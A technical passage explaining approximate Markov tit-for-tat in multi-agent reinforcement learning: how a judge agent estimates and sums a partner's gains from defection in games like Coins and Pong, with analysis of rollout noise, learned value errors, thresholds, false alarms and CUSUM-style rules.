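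Agents with different objectives scored 0.12 in one arrangement of the roles and 0.92 in the other. The debit formula suggests why. If the less favoured player is inequity-averse, it takes Disagreement coins as compensation, and a partner trained to maximise the total payoff counts this as a gain over the cooperative action. If the roles are reversed, the less favoured player never claims compensation, so there is nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues do not give this explanation, but they did observe amTFT agents in this game punishing actions that served an impartial objective. In Bach or Stravinsky, a mismatch gives both players nothing, so the judge records no gain and does not punish, and the players keep failing to coordinate.

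The 0.12 figure may overstate the harm to the original amTFT, because Stastny and colleagues replaced π^D with a harsher policy that minimises the partner's reward and counted only immediate rewards in the debit. They also report that training on the total reward in Bach or Stravinsky sometimes produced the equal outcome instead, and they discarded those runs. Choosing an objective therefore does not guarantee the matching behaviour, even in a game with two actions.

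### Accepting more than one standard

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues give the judge a set of acceptable objectives instead of one. The judge starts with one of them. When its partner departs from the corresponding policy, the judge first checks whether the partner is following a different objective. If so, the judge picks again from its set, at random in the simplest version. It punishes only if it detects actual defection.

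In the worst case in the table, replacing the inequity-averse agent with one that accepts either objective raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two players' sets had no objective in common. However, the designers have to list the objectives in advance, and the method in its current form would not help the two boats because they already have the same objective. The judge's set would have to distinguish between different ways of achieving it.

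Flexible agents are also easier to exploit. An agent that accepts either objective ends up following the inequity-averse one if its partner refuses anything else. A boat that gives way in the bay gets 1 fish a day, which is better than 0.69, but its stubborn partner gets 3. Designers therefore have a reason to build stubborn agents, and if both designers do, each boat gets 0.69 again.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design escapes this trade-off entirely. Suppose that each standard is an equilibrium, so that no player gains by departing from it alone. Then a player that keeps its own standard against a partner with a different one can do no better than if it adopted the partner's, because keeping its own means departing alone from the partner's. An agent that did better than this limit against partners with many different standards would no longer be in equilibrium, and some partner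 could exploit it.

### What an agreed objective would leave unsettled

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) notes that the sum of rewards is still a common measure of welfare in this field, but Lerer and Peysakhovich do not insist on it. They say designers can train π^C on any other objective they agree on. The experiments by Stastny and colleagues show that this substitution is possible, but the designers must agree before they train their agents. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché also have agents punish partners for departing from a shared objective. They call prior coordination on the objective the ideal scenario and say little about which one to choose.

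Changing the objective can also undermine the convergence argument. The combined reward is a sum over time steps, so the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, which lets a single controller use standard methods. Nash's product cannot be split into time steps this way. If one player earns 2 points on the first step and the other earns 2 on the second, the product of their totals is 4 (ignoring discounting), but the product of their rewards is 0 on each step. Clifton and Riché conclude that such objectives may need new learning methods. The inequity-averse objective depends on past rewards, so a controller would have to include the running totals e1 and e2 in the state.

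Designers who agree to maximise the total reward must also agree on how to measure rewards. If the second player in Bach or Stravinsky counted each of its points as 3, the total would be 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky, and the cooperative choice would switch to Stravinsky. The coin toss would still maximise Nash's product, because the choice that maximises it does not depend on the players' units. With most objectives, though, a designer could gain by misreporting its agent's preferences, a problem Clifton and Riché leave open.

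The meaning of the debit depends on the objective that π^C maximises. Even with exact values, the judge is sure to lose at least as much as the debit only if that objective is the total. Under an objective that favours equality, a partner might gain 5 points by an action that reduces the judge's return by only 0.1. The judge would still record a debit of 5 and punish accordingly, although the action raised the total by 4.9.

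Stating an objective is not enough to make agents follow it, either. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes negotiations between language-model agents, some aligned with a named ethical framework. An agent aligned with utilitarianism scored 5.170 on the study's measure for that framework, while one aligned with a framework that prioritises the worse-off scored 5.541. If two designers gave their agents the same utilitarian instructions, each judge could end up with a π^C that the other designer would not recognise as utilitarian.

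## Estimating the debit, and the errors this brings

The examples so far have used exact values of Q_CC. A real judge has to estimate them, either by simulating the game onwards from both actions or by training a neural network before the game to predict Q_CC. Lerer and Peysakhovich relied on simulation in their experiments and also tried a network in Coins. Simulation takes a lot of computation during the game. A network gives estimates almost at once, but they are least reliable for actions that cooperators rarely take, which are the ones the judge most needs to score.

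### Simulating both choices

After the partner moves, the judge checks whether π^C would have chosen the same action. If so, the debit is zero and there is nothing to simulate. If not, the judge takes a copy of the game back to the state before the move. It simulates B games in which the partner takes its actual action and B games in which the partner takes the cooperative one. Both simulated players follow π^C from the next turn on, and each game stops after M turns. The judge adds up the partner's rewards in each game, averages them within each batch, and subtracts:

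estimated D = average partner reward after a − average partner reward after a^C

As an invented example with B = 4, suppose the partner has stolen a coin. In the four games that begin with the theft, it earns 3, 1, 4 and 2 points, an average of 2.5. In the four games that begin with the cooperative action, it earns 2, 1, 0 and 2, an average of 1.25. The estimated debit is 1.25, although the true figure is about 1. The extra quarter of a point is luck, because new coins happened to appear in better places in the first batch. (To match the definition of Q_CC, the judge should also discount the simulated rewards, which this example ignores.)

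Giving matching actions a debit of zero saves computation and keeps noise out of the running total. If the judge simulated two separate batches from the same action, their averages would almost always differ. With an error of about 0.1 per comparison, 500 comparisons would add an error of about 2.2 to the total, more than the debit for two stolen coins, even if the partner had followed π^C on every turn.

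The rule helps less when π^C chooses at random. In the earlier case, π^C goes left 60% of the time and down 40%. If the judge draws its cooperative action from π^C, a partner that follows the same policy will differ from the draw 48% of the time. When they differ, the judge has to simulate both moves, although both are cooperative.

### Noise and batch size

Simulated games differ from one another because coins appear at random and the policies choose some of their moves at random. If the partner's total reward in a single game has a standard deviation of σ, and all the games are independent, the estimated debit has a standard deviation of

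σ × √(2/B)

The 2 is there because both averages are noisy. With σ = 1 and B = 200, the result is 0.1. A σ of about 1 is realistic for Coins. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, a cooperative partner collects about two coins in 50 turns, with a standard deviation slightly above 1.

An error of 0.1 hardly matters for a theft, which is worth about 1, but it is a third of the debit for the dangerous Pong shot in the earlier example and two and a half times the 0.04 points that a partner loses by stepping away from its own coin. So the judge can recognise a theft from a single estimate, but it cannot tell a slightly wasteful step from a slightly profitable one. Over many estimates, the errors can also add up by chance and push the running total past its threshold.

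Larger batches reduce this noise slowly. Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 takes 800 games per batch instead of 200, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 20,000. Games with rare, large rewards also need larger batches. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) mentions that rollouts need large batches in a version of Pong where a player who concedes a goal usually loses nothing but occasionally loses 20 points.

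Common random numbers, a standard simulation technique, could reduce the noise without extra games. The judge would pair each game in one batch with a game in the other and give both the same random events, such as the same sequence of new coins. Luck that helps the partner equally in both games would then cancel in the subtraction. If the paired rewards had a correlation of 0.9, the error with B = 200 would fall from 0.1 to about 0.03.

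This technique would work best for honest mismatches. Suppose the partner takes the other of two equally short routes to its coin. The two simulated games reach the same state after two turns and, if the simulated players' random choices are also paired, stay identical from then on, so the estimated debit is exactly zero, with no noise. After a theft, the games differ for longer because the board empties at different times, so less of the random variation cancels. But a theft produces a large debit, so the estimate can be less precise. Lerer and Peysakhovich do not appear to have used the technique.

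### Where the simulation stops

Q_CC covers the partner's whole future, and a rollout covers only M turns of it. The missing rewards do no harm if the partner is equally well placed in both batches when the simulation stops, because they would have cancelled in the subtraction. Otherwise, the size of the error is

δ^M × the difference in the partner's average future value at turn M

With a discount factor of 0.98, the first term is 0.36 for rollouts of 50 turns, 0.13 for 100 and 0.02 for 200. Long rollouts therefore make this truncation error small even if the two batches never reach similar positions.

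Short rollouts can miss a defection completely. Suppose a hard shot in Pong takes 15 turns to get past the judge's paddle, and the rollouts last 10. Every rollout ends before the point is scored, so the estimated debit is zero. Increasing the batch size B only makes the judge more certain of the wrong answer. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe rollouts as unbiased in the limit of large batches and long simulations, but larger batches only reduce the noise, and removing the bias requires longer simulations.

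Stopping the simulation early can also make a small difference look large. Suppose M = 5 and the partner, five squares from its own coin, steps away from it. In the cooperative batch, the partner reaches the coin on the last simulated turn and earns a discounted 0.92 points. In the other batch it would need seven turns, so it earns nothing before the simulation ends. The estimated debit is −0.92, while the true one is about −0.04. If the judge adds this estimate to the running total, it cancels most of the debit from a theft.

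Longer rollouts are the obvious remedy, but they can add noise because they contain more random events. Without discounting, if each turn adds about the same independent variation, the variance of the total grows in proportion to M. A judge that made its rollouts four times as long would then need four times as many of them to keep the same precision, or 16 times as much simulation in total. Discounting limits this growth. Under the same rough assumption, with a discount factor of 0.98 per turn, the standard deviation of a 200-turn total is only about 7% higher than that of a 50-turn total.

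When Stastny and colleagues rebuilt amTFT, they observed that long rollouts made the debit much more variable and led to false alarms. They switched to the immediate-reward version of the debit, which amounts to setting M = 1, but still used 20-turn rollouts to calculate the length of the punishment. Leaving out later turns did little harm in their games, but a larger batch would also have reduced the noise while still counting delayed gains.

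### Errors that more simulation cannot remove

With enough long rollouts, the judge can accurately estimate the partner's expected payoff when both players follow the learned π^C. This may differ from the payoff under perfect cooperation, because training may have left mistakes in π^C. Simulating more games does not correct those mistakes.

Suppose π^C has a flaw in one unusual position, where the partner is next to its own coin but under π^C would step away before coming back to take it. A real partner takes the coin immediately. The coin is then worth 1 point to the partner, compared with 0.96 under π^C, so the judge records a debit of about 0.04. Yet the partner has played better than π^C, and the judge benefits too because the next coin can appear sooner. A larger B or M would not change the result.

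The debit can still be correct when the judge's own half of π^C makes mistakes, because the simulated judge has the same weaknesses as the real one. Suppose an agent trained on gentle rallies in Pong misses 30% of hard shots, while a well-trained cooperator would miss 10%. The rollouts will give a hard shot a debit of about 0.3, which correctly measures the partner's gain because the partner is playing against this judge and not a better one. The simulated partner, however, is only the judge's idea of a cooperator, and a real cooperator may continue differently.

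Rollouts also need a simulator that the judge can start from any state. For Coins and Atari games, the game program itself can serve as the simulator. For a negotiation or a market, designers would first have to build a model of the environment, and its errors would affect both batches of rollouts. If the judge cannot observe the whole state, it lacks the information needed to start the simulation from the right place. Peysakhovich and Lerer call strategies like amTFT complex or impossible to implement in such games, and say that these strategies require very precise estimates of possible outcomes.

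### What the simulation costs

The judge must do this work during the game. With B = 200 and M = 50, it simulates 20,000 turns to score one action, with π^C choosing both players' moves on each turn. If the partner departs from π^C on 100 turns of a 500-turn game, the total is 2 million simulated turns. Training one policy for Coins took 40,000 games averaging 500 turns, or about 20 million turns. At these illustrative settings, judging a partner for ten games would take about as many simulated turns as training the policy did.

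Running the games in a batch saves time because the network can choose moves for 400 boards at once, but the 50 turns within each game must still be played in order.

Peysakhovich and Lerer give this amount of simulation as a reason to consider a simpler strategy, which compares the judge's own total reward with what it should have earned with a cooperator. Their agent also uses simulated games to set its standard, but it runs only 64 and advances each by one turn for every real turn. Over 500 turns, this comes to 32,000 simulated turns instead of 2 million. The designer can run them all before the game, because the standard does not depend on what the partner does.

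Preparing an amTFT judge in the same way requires knowing in advance which actions it will score. One way to prepare it for every action is to train a network to predict Q_CC.

### A network that has rarely seen a theft

The first version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper describes such a network. For each of the four moves in Coins, it outputs the partner's expected reward if the partner makes that move and both players then cooperate. The judge runs the network once and subtracts the cooperative move's value from the actual move's value. This requires no simulation, so it adds no random noise. If the two moves are the same, the debit is exactly zero.

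As cooperative agents learn, they stop taking each other's coins, so the network has fewer and fewer thefts to learn from. Most of the thefts in its training data come from early in training, when both players were still moving almost at random. Q_CC has to predict the consequences of a theft followed by competent cooperation, and these differ from the consequences of the early thefts.

Without examples of theft, the network cannot easily infer the value of stealing a coin from examples of other coins being taken. In Coins, the agents receive the board as four grids, one for each player's position and one for each colour of coin. The network learns from thousands of examples that the partner gains a point by stepping onto a coin of its own colour. The input does not show that the same is true of the judge's coins, which are in a separate grid. The network might therefore value stepping onto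 one of them like stepping onto an empty square. The estimated debit would then be close to zero, and the partner could steal without the judge noticing. The network could also overvalue a harmless but unusual move.

Such errors are easy to miss during training. Suppose that thefts make up 1 in 1,000 of the training steps, and the network undervalues each by one point but is right about everything else. Its mean squared error is only 0.001, which looks excellent. A designer would have to test the network on thefts separately to find out that it cannot detect them.

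Lerer and Peysakhovich say that learning Q_CC is hard in practice because the model has to be accurate everywhere, including in states that cooperative play does not reach, and because any bias accumulates over the game. Rollout noise also accumulates, but more slowly, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. After 100 scored actions with independent errors of 0.1, the total is typically off by about 1, whereas a network that overestimates each debit by 0.1 puts the total off by 10.

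A network's estimates might be too high in some states and too low in others. But its errors are fixed once training ends, so the same error recurs each time a partner returns to the same kind of state. A cooperative partner with an unusual habit could therefore accumulate a large debit from a small estimation error.

A selfish partner that learns by trial and error can benefit even more directly, without knowing anything about the network. If a profitable action goes unpunished because the network undervalues it, the partner earns more whenever it takes that action, so ordinary reinforcement learning will make the action more frequent. With rollouts, a profitable action can also go unpunished if M is too short or the simulator is wrong, but not merely because π^C rarely takes it.

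### A second stage of training

Lerer and Peysakhovich addressed this by training the Q-function in a separate stage, after π^C and π^D were finished. One player always follows π^C, as the tit-for-tat agent does while it is scoring its partner's moves. The other player, whose rewards the network learns to predict, mixes π^C, π^D and random moves. This trains the network on cooperation, deliberate defection, and moves that neither trained policy would make.

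The network must still learn the value of one departure followed by cooperation, even though the player in the training games may depart again on the next turn. The update rule takes care of this. For a partner that takes action a in state s, receives its own reward r and arrives in state s′, the correct update is

Q_CC(s, a) ← Q_CC(s, a) + λ × [r + δ × Σ π^C(a′|s′) × Q_CC(s′, a′) − Q_CC(s, a)]

The sum runs over all the partner's possible next actions a′, and π^C(a′|s′) is the probability that π^C assigns to each one. The learning rate λ sets how far the estimate moves towards its new target, r + δ × Σ π^C(a′|s′) × Q_CC(s′, a′). This *Bellman update* improves the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. It is *off-policy* because it assumes the player will continue with π^C, whatever the player actually does next.

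Suppose the network (or a simple table of values) gives a theft a value of 5, the same as an ordinary step. The partner steals, receives 1 point, and reaches a state worth 5.1 under π^C. The target is 1 + 0.98 × 5.1, or about 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves from 5 to 5.1. A table would need 22 visits to this state and action to bring the error below 0.1, so the second stage has to include many thefts.

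If the rule used the player's actual next action instead, the network would learn the value of stealing now and then continuing to mix theft with cooperation. Steps towards the judge's coin would then add to the debit, even when an honest partner was only passing by.

The formula in the first version of the paper leaves out the probabilities π^C(a′|s′) and adds up the values of all the next actions. With four moves, the next state would count almost four times over (4 × 0.98 = 3.92), and the estimates would grow without limit where values are positive. This must be a misprint or an oversight, since the formula could not produce a useful Q-function. The second version says that training updates all three outputs of the network but omits the rule for the Q-function. Its rule for the value function also fails to subtract the current estimate. Anyone rebuilding amTFT from these versions should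 use the update above.

In Coins, the second stage learned a Q-function good enough for the judge to maintain cooperation, but Lerer and Peysakhovich found it less efficient than rollouts. This is modest evidence for the method because Coins is very small. Each player can be on any of 25 squares, and the board holds either no coin or one coin of either colour on any square. That gives at most 31,875 states and 127,500 combinations of a state and a partner's move. A training run as long as the first, with 20 million turns, could visit each combination more than 150 times on average, and random moves will eventually produce nearly every situation that matters.

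Random moves would work much worse in Pong. A player that moves its paddle at random soon misses the ball, so it never gets far enough into a rally to try an unusual but skilful shot. The π^D part of the mixture would supply skilful attacks, but only the kinds that π^D has learned. A partner that scores in a different way could still produce states missing from the network's training data.

More recent work still depends on learned values. The 2026 method by Morri and colleagues puts the agent's own Q-function in the other player's place, so it also has to value moves that the agent may rarely make itself. For example, if the other player steals, the agent needs a good estimate of what stealing would have been worth in its own position.

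### Using simulation and learned values together

The judge does not have to choose between the two methods. It could simulate a moderate number of turns and then add a learned estimate of the partner's future reward from the state where the simulation stops:

rewards during M turns + δ^M × V_CC(state at turn M)

Here V_CC is the partner's expected reward if both players keep following π^C. Reinforcement learning uses the same combination in training. The method that trained the Pong agents added up 20 turns of actual rewards and used the network's prediction for later rewards.

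This would suit amTFT because the simulation handles the partner's unusual action, where a learned Q-function is unreliable. When the simulation ends, both players have been cooperating for M turns, so they are more likely to be in a state that cooperative training has covered well. An error in V_CC that is the same for both batches cancels. If the error differs by 0.05 between the batches and M is 20, the debit changes by only about 0.03. V_CC would also let the judge use short rollouts without missing a goal that comes just after the simulation stops.

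Like Q_CC, V_CC must predict only the partner's reward, so a designer cannot reuse the value function from the cooperative training run. But V_CC is easier to learn than Q_CC because it needs only examples of normal cooperation, which π^C can generate in any quantity.

The designer could also do the rollouts before the game, by choosing a wide range of states and partner actions, estimating each debit with large batches, and training a network to reproduce the results. The judge would then have a fast detector to use during the game, trained on examples that deliberately include thefts. But the designer would still have to think of the right states to include.

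The judge could use a learned Q-function as a filter and run rollouts only when the estimated debit looks suspicious. This would save most of the computing and prevent false alarms caused by overestimates. But if the network underestimated a theft's debit so much that it didn't look suspicious, the judge would never run the rollouts that could reveal it. Running a few rollouts on randomly chosen actions would make such errors easier to find.

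Published versions of amTFT have estimated the debit with full rollouts, the immediate-reward shortcut or a separately trained Q-function. None appears to have used common random numbers, learned values at the end of a rollout, or networks trained on rollout results. Lerer and Peysakhovich call more efficient estimation of the debit an important direction for future work.

Coins would be a good game for comparing these methods because it is small enough to calculate the right answer. Once π^C is fixed, a computer can find the value of each of the 31,875 states by directly solving a system of linear equations. A researcher could then measure each estimator's error separately on thefts, detours and equivalent routes, instead of inferring it from whether the agents kept cooperating.

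## Adding up debits and choosing the threshold

A single debit is often too small or too noisy to show whether a partner is cheating. The judge therefore adds the debits up. After each of the partner's actions it applies the update

W ← W + D

and it starts punishing when W > T. If T is too low, estimation errors alone will carry W past it and the judge will punish partners who were cooperating. If T is too high, a partner can take a lot before the judge reacts.

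### What goes into the total

W grows only while the judge plays π^C and resets to zero when punishment starts, so every cooperative phase begins with W at zero.

Debits can be negative, and the published rule puts no lower limit on W, so a partner that wastes moves builds up a credit. Later gains must use up this credit before W rises above zero.

W and T are both measured in points of the partner's reward. In Coins, T = 1 is roughly the value of one stolen coin. If a designer multiplied every reward by 10, the same play would produce debits 10 times as large, and T would have to rise to 10 to have the same effect. A designer therefore can't infer much about the right threshold for one game from a threshold that works in another.

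### Why the debits add up to the partner's gain

Each debit assumes that the partner will cooperate from the next step onwards. A persistent thief never does, so the assumption is false for every one of its debits, and adding up hundreds of them might seem to compound the error.

The errors cancel. In an invented example without discounting, a partner could expect 4 points from its current position if both players cooperated. The partner takes one step towards the judge's coin, steals it, and then collects its own next coin as π^C would.

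| Partner's action | Value before | Reward | Value after | Debit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards the judge's coin | 4.0 | 0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| Steals it | 3.9 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Takes its own coin | 4.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0 |

A value is what the partner could expect to earn if both players cooperated from that point on. Each debit is the reward plus the value after the action, minus the value before it. The value after one action is also the value before the next, so the intermediate values cancel when the debits are added. The sum is therefore the total reward plus the last value, minus the first. In the example, the partner earned 2 points, can still expect 3, and could have expected 4 if it had cooperated from the start. This gives 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, which matches the sum of the individual debits.

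The same cancellation, which mathematicians call telescoping, works with discounting if each debit is discounted too. Write V_CC(s) for the partner's value in state s when both players cooperate, and assume that π^C has a single cooperative action in each state, or that the judge averages over its actions. If the partner receives reward r_t at step t, its debit there is, on average,

D_t = r_t + δ × V_CC(s_{t+1}) − V_CC(s_t)

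Multiplying each debit by δ^t and adding up n of them gives, again on average,

Σ δ^t D_t = Σ δ^t r_t + δ^n × V_CC(s_n) − V_CC(s_0)

The first two terms on the right are what the partner actually earned and what it can still expect if it cooperates from now on. The last term is what it could have expected by cooperating throughout. The discounted debits therefore sum to the partner's total gain over cooperating throughout, however often it cheated.

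This result is known as the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for a single agent to analyse a method that improves a policy by small steps. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites their paper as one of the first to state it. In Kakade and Langford's version, which covers an endless future, the difference in value between two policies equals the average advantage of the new policy's actions, measured against the old policy, times 1/(1 − δ). With a discount factor of 0.98 that multiplier is 50, so a partner whose debits average 0.04 per step gains 2 points in discounted terms. A cooperative phase ends, so the version with n steps is more useful here. The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) also cuts the sum off after a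 fixed number of steps and keeps the leftover term.

A single-agent result applies to a two-player game only if the other player's policy stays fixed. While the judge plays π^C, its policy is fixed, so the partner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Once the judge switches to π^D, V_CC no longer describes the partner's expected payoff, and the terms stop cancelling. This is a good reason for amTFT not to add to W during punishment.

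The debits measure what the partner's actions were worth on average, so luck, such as coins of its colour appearing next to it, does not add to its total.

### Adding without discounting

Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule adds the debits without the factor δ^t, so W is not exactly the quantity in the lemma. The terms still mostly cancel, but each intermediate state leaves a small remainder, (1 − δ) × V_CC(s). A reward of this size at every step, forever, would be worth V_CC(s). Apart from small adjustments at the start and end, W equals the partner's total reward minus this remainder for each step.

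By the earlier rough estimate, a cooperative partner in Coins collects two coins every 50 turns, or 0.04 points a turn, which comes to 20 points over 500 turns. A partner that earned 30 points by also stealing 10 coins would have a W of about 10.

The undiscounted sum suits a detector better than the discounted one, because with discounting a partner could cooperate for 200 steps and then steal freely. With a discount factor of 0.98, a theft 200 steps into a phase would add less than 0.02 to a total discounted from the start of the phase. If the partner then stole a coin every 25 steps forever, all the thefts together would add less than 0.05.

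The plain sum has a smaller flaw in the other direction. To a partner that discounts at 0.98, a point it took 34 steps ago is worth about as much as 2 points now, but it adds only 1 to W. A punishment that just cancelled W would therefore leave such a partner with a net gain. The multiplier α, which makes the partner lose more than W when punished, gives the judge some margin to cover this.

### How often an honest partner sets off punishment

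So far W has contained only true gains. A real judge adds estimates, so W also accumulates their errors. The calculations below are illustrations and do not come from Lerer and Peysakhovich. They count *scored steps*, the steps where the partner's action differs from the cooperative one and the judge has to estimate a debit.

A learned Q-function might be biased. If the judge overestimates every debit by 0.01, an honest partner's total, W, reaches 1 after 100 scored steps, and with T = 1 the next step triggers punishment. Raising T to 5 only delays this until just after step 500. An equal bias in the opposite direction would hide theft at the same rate, so the partner could take five coins over 500 scored steps without increasing W.

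Random noise adds up more slowly. Suppose the partner's true debits are all zero, and the errors in the estimates are independent and roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. W is then a random walk. Its standard deviation after n scored steps is 0.1 × √n, or about 2.24 after 500 steps.

The judge reacts as soon as W passes T, so a walk that reaches T causes a false alarm even if it later falls back. Once the walk has reached T, later errors are as likely to push it up as down, so about half of the walks that reach T finish above it. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about twice the chance of finishing above T. For 500 steps and T = 1, the chance of finishing above T is 33%, and the chance of a false alarm is 65%.

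| Threshold | 100 scored steps | 500 scored steps | 1,000 scored steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 32% | 65% | 75% |
| T = 3 | 0.3% | 18% | 34% |
| T = 5 | under 0.01% | 3% | 11% |

The approximation treats the walk as continuous and so slightly overstates the risk. A standard correction lowers the 65% to about 64%.

Because W resets after each punishment, an honest partner can be punished more than once. At T = 1, it can expect about 1.3 false alarms in 500 scored steps, not counting turns spent on punishment. If both players use amTFT and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one punishes the other is 88%.

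T = 1 looks far too low under these assumptions. Yet in Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament, pairs of amTFT agents with T set to 1 earned almost as much in Coins as pairs that always cooperated. Either the agents' estimates were more accurate than those in this example, or the agents had far fewer than 500 scored steps. Fewer scored steps are quite likely, because the judge gives a matching action a debit of zero without estimating anything. The table shows how much difference that makes.

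The risk depends only on the ratio of T to the noise, so a designer can lower it by raising T or reducing the noise. Doubling T from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 65% to 37%. Halving the noise does the same but takes four times as many rollouts. To match the 3% risk of T = 5 while keeping T = 1, the designer would have to cut the noise from 0.1 to 0.02, which takes 25 times as many rollouts, or 5,000 per batch instead of 200.

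Bias is more dangerous than noise, even when it is much smaller. Adding a bias of 0.01 to the noise of 0.1 raises the risk at T = 5 over 500 scored steps from 3% to about 59%. A designer would have trouble seeing a bias that small in individual estimates, and would need to compare a few hundred of them with exact values before the average error stood out from the noise.

### What a partner can take without punishment

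Suppose the debits are exact and the partner knows T. W then equals the partner's net gain since the phase began, and the judge does nothing as long as W is at or below T. The partner can therefore cheat until W is just below T, cooperate from then on, and keep a gain of up to T for the whole game.

This caps the total debit, which is stronger than capping the debit of each action, because a partner cannot escape punishment by cheating in small amounts that add up. If every dangerous shot in Pong has a debit of 0.3 and T is 1, the fourth shot triggers punishment, whether the partner plays the shots in succession or spreads them over the game.

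The cap applies to the partner's gain, though, and the judge can lose much more. In the earlier example, the partner gained 1 point and the judge lost 3 for each stolen coin. If each theft has a debit of exactly 1, a threshold of 5 allows five thefts, so the judge can lose 15 of the roughly 20 points it would earn in 500 turns of cooperation. With a threshold of 3, it can lose 9 points, and with a threshold of 1, it can lose 3.

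The judge would also react slowly to a partner that stole every coin it could, because coins of the judge's colour appear only about once every 25 turns. At T = 1, punishment would start after the second theft, at about 50 turns. At T = 5, it would start after the sixth, at about 150 turns.

In Coins, T = 1 is almost exactly the size of a single theft, so small details decide whether the judge punishes the first one. If the judge was four steps from its coin, the theft clears the board about four turns early, which gives the partner roughly another 0.15 at 0.04 points a turn. With exact values the debit would then be about 1.15, and the judge would punish the first theft. It would let the theft go if the partner had wasted a few moves beforehand or the estimate came out a little low. At a threshold of 0.5 or 1.5, the outcome would depend much less on these details.

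A designer could also keep T secret. Suppose the judge draws T at random between 0 and 2 before the game, and punishment makes the partner lose exactly four times its recorded gain. A partner that takes its gains in small pieces then does best on average by stopping at 0.4 points, for an expected profit of 0.2. With a known threshold of 1, it could be sure of gaining a full point. False alarms would rise only slightly, from 65% to about 67% in the 500-step example. The partner would have more trouble predicting exactly when the judge will react, which goes somewhat against the aim of being easy to understand, but it only needs to know that cheating isn't worthwhile.

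### A floor at zero

A weakness of the plain sum is that a partner can build up credit. If a clumsy partner loses 0.02 points a step for 300 steps, W falls to −6. If the partner then starts stealing, the first seven thefts raise W only to 1, and punishment starts after the eighth.

At step 300, the partner can either cooperate from now on or steal seven coins without punishment, and stealing earns it more points. Its earlier blunders lost it 6 points, so it gains at most 1 point over the whole phase. That small total doesn't justify leaving the thefts unpunished, because the 6 points are gone whatever the partner does next. The judge gained nothing from the blunders and loses 21 points to the thefts.

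The obvious repair is a floor:

W ← max(0, W + D)

With the floor and exact debits, a partner never has more than T left to take, whatever it did earlier. The floor helps less if the estimator gives too much credit. Under the immediate-reward shortcut, one hesitation beside a coin cancels a theft, so a thief that alternated between the two would never push W above 1, even with the floor.

However, the floor makes false alarms more frequent. In the plain sum, a run of negative errors offsets later positive ones, which gives an honest partner some protection. The floor removes that protection. With noise of 0.1 over 500 scored steps, the chance of a false alarm rises from 65% to over 99% at T = 1, from 18% to about 36% at T = 3, and from 3% to about 5% at T = 5. A designer who adds a floor therefore also has to raise the threshold or reduce the noise.

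### A deduction at every step

Factories face a similar problem when a machine drifts slowly out of adjustment and each measurement is noisy. A standard tool for this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The encyclopedia article *CUSUM* credits it to E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge, who announced it in the journal *Biometrika* in 1954. In its one-sided form it combines a floor with a fixed deduction c:

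W ← max(0, W + D − c)

The deduction pulls the total, W, back towards zero at every step. A deduction at least as large as the bias stops the bias from making W climb. The deduction also limits how much random noise builds up in W. With noise of 0.1, T = 1 and a floor but no deduction, the average time to a false alarm is about 125 scored steps. By a standard approximation, a deduction of 0.02 raises it to about 1,000 steps, and a deduction of 0.05 to about 140,000.

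The drawback is that a partner can steal at the rate of the deduction for as long as the game lasts. With c = 0.02, a theft raises W to 0.98. W is back at zero 50 turns later, and the partner can steal again. The table compares the rules at T = 1 over 500 steps that the judge scores. The last column assumes exact debits and a partner that knows the rule.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Most the partner can gain unpunished |
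|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 65% | 1 |
| Floor only | over 99% | 1 |
| Floor, deduction of 0.02 | about 40% | 11 |
| Floor, deduction of 0.05 | under 1% | 26 |

The deduction in the last row would be too large for Coins. Coins of the judge's colour appear at a rate of about 0.04 a turn, so a partner that stole every one of them would add less to W, on average, than the deduction removes. Only thefts less than 20 turns apart would trigger punishment, and a partner could avoid it by waiting between thefts. Even a deduction of 0.02 allows 11 thefts in 500 turns. The judge would lose 33 points from those thefts, more than the 20 or so it could expect to earn.

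Applying the deduction only on scored steps would help a little, because a thief could no longer reduce its total just by following π^C. It would have to keep departing from π^C, but it can often do so without losing anything, by taking the other of two equally short routes.

No choice of c removes the difficulty completely. On average, W is the same whether the judge overestimates every debit by 0.01 or the partner really gains 0.01 a step, so any rule based on W that tolerates the bias also tolerates the defection. Measuring the bias before the game and subtracting it would work better than a blanket deduction, provided the bias is the same in the situations a defecting partner creates.

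In Coins, a simpler rule works better than any of these. The judge could ignore every debit below 0.5 and add up the rest. A theft produces a debit of about 1 on a single step, 10 times the standard deviation of the noise, so practically every theft would still count in full. An honest partner's error would count only if it exceeded five standard deviations, and the chance of that happening even once in 500 scored steps is about 1 in 7,000. The same rule would fail in the Pong Player's Dilemma, where a partner could keep playing dangerous shots worth 0.3 each without adding to W. The running total is most useful in games like that one, where each act of cheating is too small to recognise on its own.

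### Punishing on noisy evidence

Economists met the same trade-off in studying cartels. Firms that agree to limit their output can keep the price high, but each gains by secretly producing more. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled firms that see only the market price, not one another's output. The price falls when a member cheats, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore set a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement.

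When this arrangement works, no firm cheats, and every price war follows a spell of weak demand. The firms can work this out, but they still have to fight the price war. If they ignored a low price because nobody had cheated, cheating would become safe and the agreement would collapse.

When all of an amTFT judge's partners are honest, every alarm is false. Raising the threshold T until the alarms stop would prevent these errors, but a partner that knew the judge did this could gain almost without limit by defecting.

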